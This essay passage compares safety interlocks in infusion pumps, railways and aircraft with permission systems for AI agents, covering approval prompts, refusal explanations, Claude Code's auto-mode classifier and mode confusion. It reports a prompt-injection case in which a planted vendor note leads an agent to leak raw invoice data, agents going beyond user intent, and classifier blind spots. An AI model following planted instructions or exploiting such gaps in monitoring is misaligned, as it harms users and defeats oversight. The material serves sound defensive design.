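Another option is to make more limits hard. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017) examined 65,680 entries for drugs that raise blood pressure, from before and after five hospitals introduced hard upper limits for these drugs. The alert rate fell. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as training, but it suggests that hard limits don't necessarily increase alerts.

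### Leaving the drug library

Pumps also have a basic mode, in which the nurse enters a rate by hand and the library's limits don't apply. Nurses can therefore bypass even a hard limit by using basic mode, so the pump lacks the complete mediation that Anderson's reference monitor requires.

Nurses bypass the library much more often in some hospitals and units than in others. In the data from Souza and colleagues, they bypassed it for about 4% of infusions overall, 13% in the newborn unit and 27% at the worst institution. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital where only 46% of infusions used the library at first. The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a hospital where all six intensive care units always used the library, while other departments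 bypassed it 34% of the time. According to the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a 2016 study attributed about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations to bypassing the smart pump or its library.

Carelessness is only one reason nurses bypass the drug library. Nurses told Melton and colleagues that the library listed too few of the fluids their unit used. The hospital in the review changed some limits that were too strict. Pumps need a basic mode because refusing every drug missing from the library would sometimes harm a patient, but nurses also use that mode to get around inconvenient limits. The pump agent can do without a basic mode because it can defer an unlisted drug to the pharmacist, and a nurse can still set the pump by hand in an emergency.

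### A generic pump that anyone can check

The FDA, which regulates infusion pumps in the United States, says in describing its software research that inspecting how a manufacturer develops software gives only indirect evidence about the software itself, and that only the simplest systems can be tested comprehensively. Pump software can exceed 100,000 lines of code. FDA researchers and universities therefore began to publish generic pump models and safety requirements that manufacturers can adapt and use to check their own designs.

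Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, worked with the FDA's model of a pump for pain relief, on which the patient can press a button for an extra dose. They translated the model by hand into state machines with clocks and used the model checker UPPAAL to examine every possible run. One requirement is that the patient can't get an extra dose during the test that the pump runs when it starts up:

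```
always:   not (start-up test in progress and extra dose requested)
```

The FDA's list contains 97 requirements. Kim and colleagues sorted them as follows:

| Requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| formalized and verified in the model | 20 |
| could be formalized, but the model lacks the necessary detail | 23 |
| can't be formalized, but engineers can check them on the finished pump | 31 |
| too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 |

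The model satisfied all 20 requirements in the first row, about a fifth of the list. Some of the formulas also don't capture the whole requirement. One requirement forbids extra doses whenever the pump is in an alarm state, but the formula printed for it mentions only the alarm for an unknown drug. Another limits the start-up test to a set number of seconds. The model doesn't represent how long the test really takes, so Kim and colleagues proved instead that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long.

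The researchers then generated code from the verified model and ran it on the hardware of a used pump. The parts that connect this code to the buttons and the clock had to be written by hand, and no proof covers them, so the researchers tested the pump's behaviour against the model's. *Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype* applies similar methods to the screen and buttons, using a theorem prover to check the interface against FDA requirements.

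One of the verified requirements is that the pump must raise an alert if someone pauses the infusion for longer than a set number of minutes. The pump's designers included this requirement because they recognized that stopping the pump is safe only for a limited time.

### When refusing is safe

Refusal is a safe default only where doing nothing is safe, as the earlier example of the car approaching a wall showed. If doing nothing would cause harm only after some time, it is safe to hold the action as long as the wait ends before the harm would occur and the action will still work then.

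| Refused action | What happens without it | When this is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| a train entering the next section | the train stands still | there is a fire on board |
| spoilers and reversers | the aircraft keeps its speed | it is already on the runway |
| a higher infusion rate | the old rate continues | the patient's blood pressure is collapsing |

Even on railways, where stopping is almost always right, there are exceptions. In 1972, a Japanese express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel. Its crew stopped the train at once, as the rules required, and 30 people died. The railway later changed its rules so that a burning train keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

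For every action in its policy, the hospital should therefore also ask what happens to the patient if the pump never carries out the request, and how long the request can safely wait. For most changes in rate, the old rate can continue for the ten or fifteen minutes that a nurse needs. For a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, one minute may be too long. A hold that turns into a refusal when it expires would then be the wrong design, even though it never lets an unchecked rate through. The hospital could instead authorize a small increase in advance, within the doctor's order, and have a nurse called when the increase happens. Like the partly raised spoilers, this limits the harm if the request is wrong and gains time if it is right.

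This doesn't justify permitting an action whenever refusing it looks risky. At Warsaw, no default could have been safe in both situations, because the same command was deadly in the air and necessary on the ground. Such cases call for better evidence about which situation applies, or a partial action that does little harm in either.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

All three systems control few actions. An interlocking has a fixed track plan and a list of routes, and the generic pump has just over 50 states and 100 transitions. An engineer can go through such a list in advance and work out what would happen if the system refused each entry. Nobody can do this for an agent with a shell, because no such list exists.

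The physics is also well known. Engineers can use a train's speed and brakes to calculate how long a cancelled route must stay locked, and an aircraft's speed and deceleration to calculate how much runway it needs. No such formula predicts what a customer will do after receiving a wrong email, or how long a supplier will wait for a payment.

Agents also carry out tasks in several steps, so doing nothing can become dangerous halfway through. Suppose the pump agent pauses an infusion to prepare a new rate, and the policy then refuses the new rate. Each decision may be correct by itself, but the patient is left without the drug. An interlocking avoids this problem by checking and locking the whole route before the train moves. The hospital could likewise treat "pause, change the rate and restart" as a single action that the engine permits or refuses as a whole. If an agent plans each step only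 after seeing the result of the last one, there may be no complete sequence of steps to check in advance.

The main danger in all three fields is mistakes by people and equipment, whereas an agent may read text from someone who is trying to get a particular action permitted. Line 14's record provides little evidence about how rules hold up against an opponent who searches for the one case they don't cover. A pump agent whose only tool sets a rate is still much more like an interlocking than like an agent with a shell, but each new tool adds actions, and somebody has to work out when the agent should refuse them.

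## Telling users and operators what was decided and why

If the ward misunderstands a policy engine's decision, a patient can be at risk even when the decision is right. The nurse who receives a held request needs the facts relevant to her answer. After a refusal, the staff and the agent need information about which rule failed and whether anything can change the result. Everyone who works near the pump agent needs to know in advance what it can do without asking. The hospital should write a separate message for each of these purposes.

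### What a confirmation request has to show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask "Allow this action?" Reading a command may not tell the user what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system, Caper, that runs each command once in a container it can restore, records what the command does, and then keeps or undoes the result. The tests paired some dangerous tasks with safe versions that had the same request and command but ran a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions.

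Sometimes even the effect of a single action is not enough to explain a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all ordinary, but the request is wrong because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

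They tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
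| the same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either design. Safe approvals fell only slightly, which matters because a prompt that made people reject everything would also reduce unsafe approvals.

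For the pump agent, a request that follows these findings could look like this:

```
CONFIRM A RATE CHANGE                                   bed 4, request 2217

Change            18 mL/h  →  30 mL/h
Effect            18 mg    →  30 mg of the drug per hour
Earlier today     the agent raised the rate from 10 to 14, then to 18 mL/h
Doctor's order    up to 35 mL/h, entered at 08:40

Why you are asked    rates above 20 mL/h need a nurse's confirmation
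Until you answer     the pump keeps running at 18 mL/h
If nobody answers    10:10  the nurse in charge gets this request
                     10:15  the request expires, the rate stays at 18 mL/h,
                            and the system notifies the doctor

[Confirm 30 mL/h]    [Reject this rate]    [Reject all increases until 18:00]
```

The line about earlier changes serves the same purpose as the combined effect in the invoice example. Each of the first two increases was small enough to go through without a nurse, so this is the first time anyone on the ward has to consider that the rate will have tripled since the morning. Every value comes from the record, and the agent's argument for the change doesn't appear.

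The two reject buttons follow a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. With only one reject button, an agent refused 30 mL/h may ask for 29. The paper, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also warns that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue rather than a stable preference, which is a reason to leave out an "always confirm" button.

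Stating the effect creates a new risk, that people may trust the statement when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to produce the evidence for these statements, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. They have not yet studied whether people notice a false or incomplete statement. The effect of a single pump can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but for an agent with many tools, the effect can be the hardest part of the message to get right.

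### Finding the rules behind a refusal

Suppose the agent requests 30 mL/h for the patient in bed 7. The patient's kidneys are failing, and the doctor has ordered up to 22 mL/h. The hospital has also added a rule that permits rates beyond the doctor's order, up to the hard limit, while the ward's emergency protocol is active. Assume that a nurse has confirmed the rate, since a request that a confirmation could release would be on hold. The engine then permits 30 mL/h under this formula:

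```
permit  ⇔  (order ∨ emergency) ∧ kidneys

order       the rate is within the doctor's order               false
emergency   the emergency protocol is active                    false
kidneys     the rate is at most 25, or the kidneys are healthy   false
```

All three conditions fail, but not all of them are needed to explain the refusal. A set of failed conditions is an explanation if the engine would still refuse with every other condition satisfied. To find the smallest explanation, a program tests the sets with one condition first, then those with two, and so on:

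| Conditions that fail | Decision if all others are satisfied |
|---|---|
| order | permit |
| emergency | permit |
| kidneys | refuse |
| order and emergency | refuse |

The kidney rule is the smallest explanation. The other two conditions form a second explanation, but only together. With six failed conditions there are only 63 sets to test, but the number roughly doubles with each added condition. For long lists, the program can instead start with all the failed conditions and try removing them one at a time. If the engine still refuses without a condition, that condition stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. This takes one evaluation per condition and always produces an explanation in which every condition is necessary, but it may not be the smallest one. For example, if the program tries removing the kidney rule first, it ends with the other two conditions. Both methods assume that satisfying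 a condition can never turn a permit into a refusal, which is true of this formula.

The smallest explanation is a correct answer to "why?" but a poor guide to what to do next. If the kidney unit made an exception for this patient, the engine would still refuse because of the doctor's order. A cure is a set of conditions that would lead to a permit if they were satisfied. Here the smallest cures are "kidneys and order" and "kidneys and emergency". Every cure has to include at least one condition from each explanation, since otherwise all the conditions in that explanation would still fail. The message should therefore begin with the smallest explanation but also list everything that a cure requires:

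```
REFUSED: 30 mL/h                                        bed 7, request 2218

The pump is still running at 18 mL/h.

Kidney unit rule    no rate above 25 mL/h while the kidneys are failing
                    (laboratory result of 06:15)
                    A nurse's confirmation can't lift this rule.
Pharmacy rule       the doctor has ordered no more than 22 mL/h,
                    and the emergency protocol is not active

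Possible now        up to 20 mL/h without a confirmation
                    above 20 and up to 22 mL/h with a nurse's confirmation
For a higher rate   call the doctor
```

Pressing a button can't correct failing kidneys, so the message offers a different rate. A message refusing 60 mL/h would be shorter, giving only the hard limit and the fact that no confirmation on the ward can lift it. Without that second piece of information, a nurse might spend ten minutes looking for a colleague with more authority while the patient waits.

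The agent should get a shorter version of the explanation. It benefits from knowing the rule, and LeanGuard's reasons helped agents recover slightly more refused actions. But "permitted if the kidney status were normal" is a dangerous hint to give an agent that can write to the patient's record, or someone who has planted instructions in the agent's input. The hospital can tell the agent which rule failed and which rates are permitted, and send the staff any fix that involves changing a record or an order.

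A plain-language reason can also misstate a decision that a verified engine got right, because the proof about the engine doesn't cover the explanation. "Refused because 30 is above 25 mL/h" doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, and a nurse who reads it may conclude that no patient can have 30 mL/h. Fixed texts attached to each rule, with values filled in from the decision context, are safer than explanations that a language model writes afterwards. If a model rewords them, the rule and the values should stay visible beside its text. The engine can also check some of the claims in the message. For example, before the message offers 22 mL/h with a confirmation, the engine can evaluate that exact request to make sure it is permitted.

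### What people do with approval requests

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve. As with the infusion pump alerts that nurses override, the approval rate doesn't measure how many wrong requests got through.

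Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they review plans more closely. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

To measure errors, Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a second language model (the classifier), rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

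| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone (943 instead of 937). Under the costs assumed earlier for the pump, an approver who stops only 13.6% of wrong requests is also too unreliable to make a hold worthwhile.

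Anthropic published these results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it was defending a product change. With more than a thousand testers, the large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the testers probably did worse than they would at their own work because they had no project of their own to lose. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. That rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

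Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show what would happen if the same people switched modes.

In independent studies, people caught far more, though under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

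| Study and design | People | Share of requests that were wrong | Wrong requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1,053 | one prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

"Wrong" has a different meaning in each study. In Yan's study, approving an extra action was not always a mistake, because a participant may have liked the idea. When every action required approval, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

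The most likely reason for the gap is that wrong requests were common in the independent studies, and reviewing them was the participants' whole job. A ward is closer to Anthropic's test, since nearly every request will be fine and the nurse has other work. But she also knows her patient and is responsible for the outcome, so her catch rate could be anywhere in this range. The hospital can measure it by occasionally showing nurses a test request with a planted error, provided the monitor can never send that request to a pump.

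### Asking less often, and the trouble with a classifier

People who get too many prompts may turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts told the user too little. A hospital that prompts staff about every action therefore risks having them bypass the check.

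Users can also oversee an agent without approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

Yan's study gives no support to the idea that fewer prompts or self-written rules are enough to make people careful. In one condition, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. Participants approved 46.1% of those 7, compared with 40.3% when they decided on all 18 actions. In another condition, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw. The comparison isn't fully random,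 because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the condition with rules, and an 18-action day is too short to produce much fatigue.

Anthropic lets the classifier answer instead of the user. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about anything the first flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output, so the agent can't use them to lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

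Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

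The main objection is that all this evidence comes from tests, which don't prove what the classifier will do with an untested request. Yan cites another benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's "hard denies" cover actions the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says, such as sending secrets to an outside server. Even these rules have no effect if the classifier fails to recognize the action.

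Some of the favorable tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. A company that Anthropic commissioned made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with no permission checks, so the test could hardly show how much auto mode adds. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't work, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier would stop a malicious package that poses as a normal step in running a project's tests.

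This objection rules out using a classifier to enforce the pump's hard limit. A classifier could still flag requests that are within the limits but deserve a nurse's attention, such as 19 mL/h for a patient who needs 5. If the fixed rules decide first and the classifier can only turn a permit into a hold, a miss leaves the patient no worse off than without the classifier, and a false alarm takes up a nurse's time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

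### When the operator is thinking of a different mode

Operators who supervise an agent all day rely less on single messages than on a mental model, their idea of how the system behaves. Many systems respond to the same event differently depending on their mode. Mode confusion occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator has in mind. For example, a pilot who expects the autopilot to level off at a chosen altitude will be surprised if it is in a mode that keeps climbing.

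*Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) proposes searching for such surprises before they happen. An engineer describes the machine as one automaton and the operator's beliefs as another. A model checker then runs both on the same events and reports any sequence after which the operator would expect something different from what the machine does. With 10 machine states and 5 belief states, it has at most 50 pairs of states to check.

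The result shows where the designers should change the system, the training or the procedures. Writing down the beliefs is the harder part. An engineer can take them from the manual or from interviews, but operators' beliefs differ, and the search finds surprises only for the beliefs that someone has written down.

Claude Code is a good candidate for this method. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. For each mode, the last column below gives a belief that an operator could easily form from its name or general purpose. These beliefs are guesses, not survey results.

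| Mode | What runs without a prompt | A plausible but wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| `default`, also called Manual | file reads in the working folders and some other actions that need no approval | it asks about everything |
| `acceptEdits` | file edits as well, and commands such as `mv` and `cp` | it accepts only edits |
| `plan` | file reads, and commands that the classifier approves if auto mode is available | it only reads |
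| `auto` | whatever the classifier doesn't block | it asks the user about every risky command |
| `dontAsk` | file reads and pre-approved tools; it denies nearly everything that would need a prompt | it does everything without asking |
| `bypassPermissions` | nearly everything | it ignores all prohibitions too |

The user's own rules add further states. Many users have a rule that allows any Python command, which in effect allows any program. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside so that the classifier can check these commands, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Suppose an operator with this rule believes that Manual mode asks before every command. Following Rushby's procedure by hand gives this run:

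| Event | What the operator expects | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|---|
| a session starts in auto mode | the classifier checks commands | the same |
| the agent runs a Python script | the classifier checks it | the same |
| the operator switches to Manual for a delicate task | a prompt before every command | the rule for Python applies again |
| the agent runs another Python script | a prompt | the script runs without a prompt or a classifier check |

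The operator switched modes to be more careful, but doing so removed the only check on the script. This could affect many people. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had a rule of this kind in June 2026, and another 5% allowed any shell command. A simple remedy would be to show a notice when the operator switches, listing the broad rules that are coming back into force.

Other differences depend on how a session starts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which is not an Anthropic publication, says that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while sessions a program starts with `claude -p` begin in Manual. If the main agent is in auto mode, a helper agent's own mode setting has no effect. The handbook corrected its account of the permission modes in August 2026 and again in November. If manual writers struggle to keep up, ordinary users'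 understanding of the modes is probably out of date too.

Operators can also mistake an instruction to the model for a rule that the system enforces. Users write instructions such as "never commit secrets" in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which the model reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such security instructions with the controls built into Claude Code. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of them, but only 35% of its matches agreed with the human labels. No permission pattern checks whether a file contains a secret, so that instruction depends entirely on the model's compliance.

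The standing display should therefore show what the monitor enforces at this moment. For the patient in bed 4, it could look like this:

```
PUMP AGENT, BED 4                        ACTIVE, policy 14 since 06:00 today

Sets the rate alone     up to 20 mL/h
Needs a nurse           above 20 and up to 35 mL/h
Refused                 above 35 mL/h without a new doctor's order
                        above 40 mL/h always

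Changed today           nurse's confirmation now starts at 20 mL/h, was 25
Waiting                 30 mL/h, expires at 10:15
Pump                    running at 18 mL/h

[Pause the agent (the infusion continues)]
```

The program should compute these ranges from the policy and the patient's record, because a hand-typed list will eventually conflict with the engine. The button's wording addresses a predictable mode confusion. The pump and the agent can be paused independently, and a nurse who pauses one may believe she has paused both.

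### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

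These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the pump agent.

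Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A hospital could comply while asking nurses for few confirmations, if they understood the limits and could step in at any time. Prompting nurses before every action would be weak evidence of effective oversight if they approved 97% of the prompts without reading them. For a pump, halting in a safe state usually means continuing the infusion, so stopping the agent should leave the pump running at its last permitted rate and alert a nurse to check it.
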